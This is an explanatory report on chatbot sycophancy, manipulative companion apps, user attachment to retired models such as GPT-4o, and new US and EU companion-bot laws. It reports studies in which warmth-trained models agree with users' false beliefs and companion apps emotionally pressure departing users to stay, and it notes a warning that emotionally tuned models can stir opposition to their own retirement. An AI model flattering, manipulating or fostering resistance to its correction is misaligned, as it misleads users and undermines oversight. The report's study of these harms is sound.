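Friends might correct what a flattering chatbot gets wrong, but a study of a single conversation can't show whether they do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. One group used no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. They discussed situations in which agreement could be harmful, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. A second step removed any remaining praise from the neutral version's replies.

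People who used the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. With a difference of that size, a random person from the agreeable group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

Participants who used the neutral version felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the agreeable version, the gap was only 0.13 points. The agreeable version didn't reliably make people feel less understood by their friends and families. The researchers suggest that those relationships became less satisfying because the chatbot came so close to making people feel equally understood.

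The effect is small, and the measure was planned as exploratory. The group without a chatbot didn't answer the weekly questions about social life, so the trial can't show whether the agreeable version left people less satisfied than having no chatbot. The agreeable version also didn't affect emotional wellbeing compared with the other versions. But in a separate experiment with 592 people, a single agreeable conversation made people expect explaining the same problem to a friend or relative to take more effort. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. If that feeling lasted, some people might confide less in their friends, though three weeks of use did not make anyone measurably withdraw.

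Letting people choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to solve this. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Preference training on choices like these would push a model towards agreement.

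### Training a model to sound warm

Models can also become more sycophantic when the developer rewards only a friendlier style. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ordinary chatbot replies more warmly while keeping their meaning and facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warmer models questions with known answers.

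| Type of question | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness, and about 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model says it is sorry he feels that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

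The researchers also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. Length doesn't explain them either. The warm replies were shorter, but the increase in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for this. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

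The warm models performed about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer that ran only these tests could have concluded that it had changed only the tone.

All five models are now old, and large companies use more elaborate training methods that might preserve accuracy. The study shows that training for warmth alone can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a model that is both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both qualities together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

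Their finding is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who found that a warm tone didn't change readers' judgments when the verdict was kept fixed. Warmth training changed the verdicts as well as the tone.

### When a user says goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving after they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined conversations from two real chatbots and an earlier experiment, and found that between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye. An app can tell that users are about to leave when they say goodbye instead of just closing it.

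The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular companion apps, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, never used emotional manipulation.

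In a later experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would want to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| It has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
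| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 70 |

The hint of something left unsaid kept people talking by making them curious, while the other messages often provoked angry replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt, even when the message seemed designed to cause it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

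The pleading reply added the least time and was among the most resented. The teasing reply kept people longest, and they resented it no more than an ordinary goodbye. A company that tests many replies and keeps whichever holds users without causing complaints would end up with the teasing reply, even if nobody there meant to manipulate anyone.

These results don't show that such messages make people dependent. The longest average delay was just over a minute and a half, in a study that paid participants and told them when to say goodbye. The audit also can't show that the companies wrote or trained the replies on purpose. A language model that has read a lot of fiction can play a clingy partner without special training, and users create many of the characters on some of these apps. But companies can test for such replies, as the researchers did, and Flourish's result shows that a companion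 app can respond to a goodbye without them.

### Feelings, life stories, memory, notifications and voice

There is less evidence about individual human-like features, because most experiments change several at once. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, can't show which part of a warm personality made people sadder to say goodbye. In the experiment on style by Cheng and colleagues, a more emotional and informal reply didn't make people more likely to return, but each person read only one reply.

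**Claimed feelings.** "I missed you" is false when an ordinary chatbot says it, because the chatbot does nothing between messages. That is reason enough to object, even if the statement pleases the user and there is no proof of harm. A chatbot can show concern without claiming to suffer when the user is away. OpenAI published a sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI over people. The reply is designed to discourage reliance, and it describes the chatbot's role as "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". But it also claims that the chatbot is "really glad" the user enjoys their talks, and it ends with a question that invites another message.

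**Life stories.** An invented life gives users something to be curious about. De Freitas and colleagues quote a companion telling a departing user that it took a selfie that day. They didn't test life stories separately from other ways of keeping users engaged. A restrained product would limit such stories to fiction the user has requested, and drop the character if the user sincerely asks what is real.

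OpenAI found that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happens broadly. People can feel understood without it. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, that feeling grew even though the chatbot retained nothing between conversations. Memory can also protect users, for example by letting a company connect warning signs they mention on different days. A restrained version would let users see and delete what it has stored. It could remember someone's allergies but ignore their political opinions when answering a factual question.

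**Notifications.** None of these experiments tested notifications, but the closest evidence, the farewell study, suggests that a hint of unread news would bring people back more effectively than a plea. Notifications also reach people who are busy with something else. A restrained product would send one only when the user has asked for a reminder or a task needs attention. AI agents working in the background have good reason to notify users, for example when they finish booking a flight, but a companion has no good reason to message someone to say it is lonely.

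**Voice.** De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-like agents, such as those with voices or animated faces, led people to disclose more, trust more and comply more. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Developers could keep the voice clear and pleasant, without sighs or whispers that suggest intimacy, and always let users switch to text.

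### The case for warmth

Restraint has drawbacks too, because some people will talk about a problem only if the listener seems kind. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which many young people said they find it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist. According to De Freitas and colleagues, earlier experiments found that AI companions eased loneliness because people felt heard. A man who would close the app after one impersonal sentence might keep talking to a warmer chatbot long enough to mention that he has stopped taking his pills, which would give the chatbot a chance to direct him to help.

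OpenAI makes a similar argument. It wants ChatGPT to give people a supportive space to work through their feelings and to guide them towards friends, family or professionals when appropriate, and warmth could help with both.

As in the British trial, the comfort seems brief. People in the three-week trial felt better after agreeable conversations than after neutral ones, but their general wellbeing was no better. Neither trial tested whether warmth helps someone in trouble speak up.

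Warmth also doesn't require agreement. A good nurse can be gentle with a frightened patient and still tell him that he has been taking the wrong dose. A developer can test a chatbot for this combination by asking it the same medical questions twice, once plainly and once as someone who is upset. If it makes more mistakes the second time, it isn't ready for upset users, who need its kindness most.

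### What developers promise and test

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to avoid sycophancy. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic similarly writes in its constitution, which explains how Claude should behave and why, that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled.

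These commitments address the right problem, but outsiders can't easily check them. The company decides what counts as beneficial time on its site, and it doesn't publish the full details of its rewards. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and that the Spec covers the model, not the whole product. A model could follow every rule while the app around it sends unwanted notifications.

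In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Another model grades each answer against the company's policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement. In a sample of 507, they judged that the October version gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, whereas the model-graded failure rate had fallen by 95% since August. The two figures needn't match, because they compare the October version with different older models. But clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time in reviews like these, so a score of 97.6% measures how well the answers fit OpenAI's policy rather than a standard that experts share.

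OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. The model also improved on a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with anyone, or engage in romantic role-play with minors. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because the tests and graders change. The 97.6% from 2025 therefore doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

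Such tests can show that a model handles a lonely user's worst moments better than the previous one. They can't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases. They are also designed to find answers that break a rule, but a user can grow attached over hundreds of answers that break none. A greeting such as "Welcome back, how did the interview go?" would pass any reasonable test, but its effect after sixty evenings depends on what else the user has in her life. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore call for tests of sustained use. A developer could follow volunteers for several months and ask about their friendships, sleep and ability to stop using the chatbot, as well as whether they liked it.

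## Changing or withdrawing an assistant people are attached to

When a developer decides a chatbot is too flattering or intimate and corrects it, attached users can suddenly lose the companion they knew. The correction protects new users but can hurt existing ones, and it hurts more of them if users easily grew attached to the old version. Developers also retire models for ordinary reasons such as cost, and the loss may feel much the same to an attached user.

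### Replika in 2023

In February 2023, Luka abruptly removed erotic roleplay from its companion app, Replika. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but Luka also applied the change to adult subscribers outside Italy. Some of them took it as a romantic rejection, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

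*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their changed companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". The companions still answered messages, so users experienced the ambiguous loss that De Freitas and Cohen warn about. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down a few months later, some users held digital funerals, and others tried to rebuild their companion on a different service.

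### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but its removal drew much larger protests than most software updates do. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's announcements and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), and the last one comes from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
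| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it in ChatGPT, and most users lose access |
| Within days | OpenAI restores it for paying users after protests |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Individual users lose it |
| 3 April 2026 | Business customers lose it in the custom chatbots they had built |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned end of access for companies that build their own apps on it |

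OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. It retired the model once newer ones offered adjustable warmth and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that means 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it is about 800,000 people. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because it was available only to paying users.

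The protesters had several motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that carried the campaign's hashtag in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment, 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", while a creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

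Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months and had a small version of GPT-4o classify them. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 29% cited users' rights and 28% said nothing else was as good, though a post could count in two categories. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, all using the campaign's hashtag, so they show what campaigners thought but can't tell us how many users grieved.

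Lai also found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. This is plausible, but Lai's evidence is that certain phrases appeared in the same posts, which can't show that one grievance led to the other.

### Research on grief after an update

De Freitas and colleagues compared how people wrote before and after the two updates. Boles reports that they classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after each update.

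| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss became more common in both forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The shift was larger among Replika users, which may reflect the app's focus on intimacy. But Luka also made its change more abruptly, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, so the comparison can't show whether the difference came from the kind of product or the way the company changed it.

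The study counts posts rather than people, so the negative share can rise even if most members feel no worse. If a forum had 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative, and 400 more angry posts arrived while its regular members carried on as before, the negative share would rise from 13% to 38%. The mental-health figures are also based on words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which are not diagnoses. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person, and thinks that both their circumstances and the apps' design contribute. The results are good evidence that updates cause some users real distress, but they don't show how many users are affected or for how long.

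Poonsiriwong and colleagues closely read about 800 Reddit posts about losing or leaving an AI companion to see how people cope. Users who thought the change was reversible often tried repeatedly to undo it. One kept feeding old conversations into a chatbot to revive a companion, and described being unable to stop "this cyclical sequence of pain". Users who had chosen to leave seemed to find it easier to move on. But people who are ready to leave would probably cope better anyway, and the paper's summary table lists repeated repair attempts as a common response to chosen endings too. Still, the findings give developers a reason to say clearly whether a change is permanent.

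### Notice and gradual change

Companies should at least tell users in advance. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5, then later gave 15 days' notice before retiring it for good. *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 leaves ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, and users have had about four weeks' notice. They protested again, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans consider the replacement inferior, a problem that advance notice doesn't solve.

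OpenAI has promised to be clear about "what's changing and when", but that promise sets no minimum period. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is more specific and lists tentative dates before which the company won't retire a model, such as 5 February 2027 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's help page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has historically begun retiring most models about a year after release. That information would be most useful on the first day, before users become attached, but few new users are likely to look for it on a help page.

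Giving notice is harder to defend when the old version is harmful, because the company keeps exposing people to it during the notice period. A company can sometimes remove the harmful behavior without changing the personality. For example, it could immediately stop a companion from confirming delusions but keep its familiar tone for another month. If it can't, it should withdraw the model at once and explain why. OpenAI had described lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, but its announcement retiring GPT-4o mentions low use and better replacements without mentioning emotional reliance. If emotional reliance was also a reason, attached users deserved to be told.

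A gradual change might soften the loss. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that developers can adjust a model's warmth by degrees, so a company could lower it over several months. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose running old and new versions side by side, or letting a companion mention the coming change in conversation. Nobody has tested whether any of this reduces grief. A slow change that the company doesn't announce could make things worse, since users would not know whether their companion was still changing or whether they could reverse the change.

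OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. The aim was reasonable if the second model handled distress better, but a user who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could lose it just when she was upset. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) cites emerging evidence that abrupt refusals and overly restrictive safety behaviour can cause distress. A short message explaining the switch would at least spare the user from guessing what had happened.

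Character.AI gave minors notice and a daily time limit before it closed open-ended chat to them. Some users still described the ban as "absolute hell". Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban much needed, but they object to ending these relationships without helping people through it.

Any farewell should be honest about what is ending. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Companion apps should not copy this, because it encourages attached users to see a software change as a death. A plain message from the company giving the date and the reason would be better.

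### Records and continued access

Users should be able to download their conversations, along with any stored memories and instructions that shaped the character. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that such records help people make sense of the relationship. The records can also make it harder to move on, as with the user who kept trying to revive a companion from old chats. Anthropic suggests on its help page that users ask Claude to review favourite conversations and write instructions for itself based on them. This is convenient for someone who liked a concise writing style, but it could carry a flattering or delusional relationship over to the next model.

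The possibility of misuse is a weak reason to withhold the records. Adler could establish how ChatGPT had misled Allan Brooks only because Brooks had the transcripts. Users harmed by the old version may need their transcripts most, to show a doctor or support a complaint. The company can provide the full record without offering to recreate the character.

Many campaigners want continued access. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 gave paying users about six more months with GPT-4o. But it also showed that protest could bring a model back, which may have made the final retirement harder to accept.

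OpenAI gave business customers longer transitions than individuals. Businesses kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots for seven weeks after individual users lost it, and under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large organisations and universities can switch on some older models for a limited period. A person who has confided in one model every night for a year also has a good case for extra time, comparable to that of a company with software to update. OpenAI could offer her the same period unless the model was dangerous.

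Anthropic has gone furthest in preserving old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It recognises that some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, but explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Users can't talk to a model that is only stored, though, and Anthropic's stated hope of making past models available again one day may encourage some to keep waiting.

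Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, keeping it available to all paying subscribers after retiring it on 5 January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it isn't promising to do the same for every model.

Some GPT-4o supporters want OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that others can run it. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, describes an October 2026 proposal to release the finished model without its training data or methods. OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run it. But if a model harms some of its users, publishing it would be the worst option, because the company could no longer correct it, add safeguards or withdraw it.

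Keeping a harmful version available is hard to justify, even for a small group. The people who choose to stay are probably more attached than average, so a risk estimate based on all users would be too low for them. If the danger is mainly to children, however, a company can restrict the old version to adults. Luka might have avoided much of the distress this way, provided it could reliably check users' ages.

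### Human support

Support from a person is the only measure that becomes more necessary when the old version was harmful. Someone who loses a companion may also lose the place where she talked about suicide, and someone whose delusions the companion encouraged may need help recovering from them. An automated message from the same company is a poor substitute, as Brooks found when OpenAI's support staff sent him stock replies.

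Offering users human support need not be very expensive. If 1% of 800,000 affected users asked for half an hour with a trained person, that would take 4,000 hours, or 50 people working full time for two weeks. Those people could help users save their records, explain what had changed and direct anyone in danger to local services, but they could not replace long-term care. A small company might have to pay an outside organisation to do the work.

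### Does attachment give users a claim on the developer?

One argument for such a claim is that the company invited the reliance. It made the chatbot warm, gave it a memory and sold subscriptions to it, so it can't treat the results as the user's problem alone. De Freitas similarly sees attachment as dangerous because it leaves people open to emotional harm from the company's decisions.

The objection to honouring users' attachment is that it rewards the design that caused it. If distress at losing a chatbot created a right to keep it, the most manipulative products would have the strongest protection. Users' protests can also keep a company from correcting a chatbot it made hard to give up. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

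A protest against withdrawing an assistant doesn't prove that it manipulated its users. Many people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o complained about lost work, poor replacements or not having a say. A company that dismissed every complaint from an attached user could ignore the people its decisions affect most.

The two views conflict less if users have a claim to a careful ending but not to continued access. A doctor who closes her practice should warn her patients and help them find another doctor, but they can't make her keep working. A right to continued access could also make seductive design more profitable, because access brings in subscription fees. Notice, records and human support cost the company money, and support costs more when more users are attached, so a company that expects to pay for these has a reason to cultivate less attachment.

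Those costs could also tempt a company to leave a harmful version running, so its duty to correct a known danger has to come first, even if the support isn't ready. A company that withdraws a dangerous companion overnight still owes its users an explanation and help the next morning, and it can prepare both before launch. The difficulty of withdrawing a product is also a reason to be cautious about releasing it.

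## What the law requires

Legislators have begun to turn some of these duties into law, mostly for children. Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

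These laws can apply to a chatbot even if the company doesn't call it a companion. California's definition depends on abilities, such as sustaining a relationship over time. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots, the kind most people in the British survey by Kirk and colleagues used when they wanted company. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska go further, covering any bot that simulates human conversation. Every state with such a law, except Hawaii, exempts business tools and other narrow uses, such as video game characters.

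| Duty | Whom it protects | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to AI | Everyone | In force in the EU, New York, California and Hawaii; nine more states in 2027 |
| Refer suicidal users to help | Everyone | In force in New York, California and Hawaii; nine more states in 2027 |
| Remind users to take breaks | Minors | In force in California, which will replace it in 2027 |
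| Limit hours of use | Minors | California, 1 July 2027 |
| Avoid flattery and claims of emotion | Minors | New York, 1 January 2027; California, 1 July 2027 |
| Assess risks before release | Minors | California, 1 July 2027 |

### Duties to disclose

All twelve states require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, but the details differ. California's *SB 243*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. New York requires one at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. Washington also bans chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states ban this only for minors.

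Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* reports that the European Commission expects this notice to help people make informed decisions, judge how far to trust a chatbot and avoid relying on it too much. The banner experiments give little reason to think the notice will reduce overreliance, and it doesn't have to cover errors, flattery or the company's incentives.

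Several states also ban chatbots from posing as licensed mental-health professionals, and Colorado extends the ban to other professions, including lawyers and dietitians. These rules target a specific false claim that could lead someone to overtrust a chatbot and follow bad advice, so they may protect users better than a general reminder that the chatbot is software.

### Duties to interrupt or limit use

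Suicidal talk is the only subject on which all twelve state laws require a company to step in, whatever the user's age. Each law requires a procedure for detecting it and referring the user to help, and most make this a condition of offering the chatbot. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more if the warning signs are severe or keep returning. In Oregon, a company must use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving a crisis number.

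Rules on breaks and hours protect minors. SB 243 requires a break reminder every three hours if the company knows that the user is under 18. On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a stricter replacement, SB 1119. Lawmakers called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies that admit under-18s must apply these default settings from 1 July 2027:

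| Setting | Default for under-18s |
|---|---|
| One continuous session | At most one hour |
| Total per day on all the company's companion chatbots | At most two hours |
| Notifications | Off |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off, though 16- and 17-year-olds may have it if the company has controls that stop it from weakening other safeguards |

Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay fixed if no parent's account is linked to the child's. A girl who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would never see a three-hour reminder. The new limits would stop her after one hour and again at two hours. They also count total time, which seems to be a better sign of dependence than the length of one session. But they apply to each company separately, so she could switch to another company's chatbot.

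Minors in California may have less protection for six months. The act deletes the three-hour reminder and sets no later date for this, so the reminder appears to end when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, before the limits begin.

### Age checks

In most states, the protections for minors apply when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. This gives companies an incentive not to find out users' ages. California removes that incentive by requiring companies to either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. If a company doesn't check, a 40-year-old could face the two-hour limit until the company actually knows he is an adult.

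Eichen and Leong explain how the age checks will work. For apps, a phone's operating system will ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, and will give apps only an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. This reveals little about the user, but a child who borrows a parent's tablet may be identified as an adult. Websites will have to follow rules that California's attorney general is due to finish by the end of 2026. The draft rules allow companies to estimate age from a user's face, check an identity document, or use cryptography to confirm that someone is an adult without learning anything else. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" would not be enough.

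Age checks burden adults, who may have to show their face or passport before talking to a chatbot about their marriage. They also produce mistakes. If a face scan wrongly classed 1 adult in 20 as a child, a service with 10 million adult users would restrict 500,000 of them until they proved their age another way. New York's new law on chatbots and minors, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), tries to reduce the intrusion. Until more detailed rules exist, companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the data once they have tried to determine the user's age, unless another law requires them to keep it.

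While the bill was pending, the Business Council, a New York business group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill's age checks contradict its standard of "actual knowledge". The law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. But it also bans certain features unless the company has checked the user's age, so in practice a company can't rely on not knowing it.

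### Duties to avoid certain designs

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed that law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to under-18s from 1 January 2027. It covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. Adam's Law separately lists behaviours that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent.

| | New York | California |
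|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Any flattery or sycophancy | Excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context |
| Emotion | Suggesting that it has human emotions | Claiming to be capable of emotion |
| Relationship | Implying a personal relationship with the user | Simulating romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child |
| Opinions | Anything framed as its personal opinion | No specific rule |
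| Personal information | No use of anything the user revealed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Memory off by default |

Each violation in New York can cost a company up to $25,000, and the attorney general can ask a court to order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data.

Developers may struggle to tell what counts as flattery. Suppose a 14-year-old shows a chatbot her essay, and it replies that the second paragraph is excellent. If the paragraph is good, this is useful feedback, and California's wording leaves room for it. New York's law doesn't define flattery. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, making it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned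 behaviour begins. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold or shut out minors. The Business Council warned that the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools that help minors.

The attorney general can write rules that clarify the law. A rule based on a sycophancy test like the one by Cheng and colleagues would be easier to follow than a general ban on flattery.

Starting in 2027, Connecticut will prohibit companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden reply once in 10 million messages. A company with good safeguards could argue in California that it had taken reasonable measures, but in Connecticut it could hardly call the failures unforeseeable if it knew about them. Read literally, Connecticut's test could exclude every large language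 model, because none is perfectly reliable. Courts may read it less strictly, but developers have to decide what to release before courts rule.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025 for a similar reason. In an explanation quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he said he wanted to protect children without effectively banning them from using the technology.

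Adults have fewer protections against particular designs. The EU's AI Act bans deliberately manipulative techniques for users of any age, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that pleads with a user not to leave might be manipulative without meeting that test.

Companies may also challenge design rules under the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to restrict speech. Social media companies have already used this argument against a California law that bars them from using algorithms to choose posts for children without a parent's consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge again refused to block the law in August 2026, and told the companies that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech.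 This ruling could help California defend its limits on hours and notifications. It helps New York less, because a ban on stating opinions restricts what is said rather than how a company delivers it.

### Duties to assess risk before release

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. The company must consider physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must also describe how it evaluated these risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and record those steps. An update counts as substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering would probably have qualified.

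The company carries out the assessment itself and doesn't need permission to release the product. Companies must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. They also need an audit before releasing a change that their own assessment shows to be riskier for children. Auditors will report whether a company has suitable policies and follows them, which is easier to establish than whether children are better off. The public will see only a high-level summary.

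Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Children and their parents can also sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress, and sadness at losing a chatbot would probably not be enough.

The American Innovators Network complained that the bill's costs would fall disproportionately on startups, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A $200,000 audit, for example, would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million a year, but 0.04% for one that earns $500 million. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits until 2032, and lets a company cover similar chatbots in one assessment. Small companies must still check ages, assess risks and build parental controls.

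Revenue is a poor measure of risk, since a companion app that earns $50 million could have a million lonely teenage users. An exemption based on the number of child users would be better. Companies can also avoid most of these costs by excluding minors, because they then only have to check ages and publish how they do it. Some small companies will probably do this, even if their chatbots are harmless.

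### Warnings and defective design

Product-liability law protects adults as well as children. An injured person can make two main claims about how a company designed and sold its product. One is failure to warn, where the company did not tell users about a danger they would not expect and that it knew or should have known about. The other is defective design, where the product is unreasonably dangerous even when it works as intended.

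American courts commonly hold that a warning does not excuse a company's failure to make a design safer if it reasonably could have. Suppose a company sells a lawnmower without a guard over the blade. One buyer in 10,000 is injured, at an average cost of $500,000, so the expected harm is $50 per mower. A $10 guard would prevent nearly all of these injuries. A sticker that reads "Keep hands away from blade" doesn't excuse leaving out the guard, because the danger remains, careful people slip, and small children can't read.

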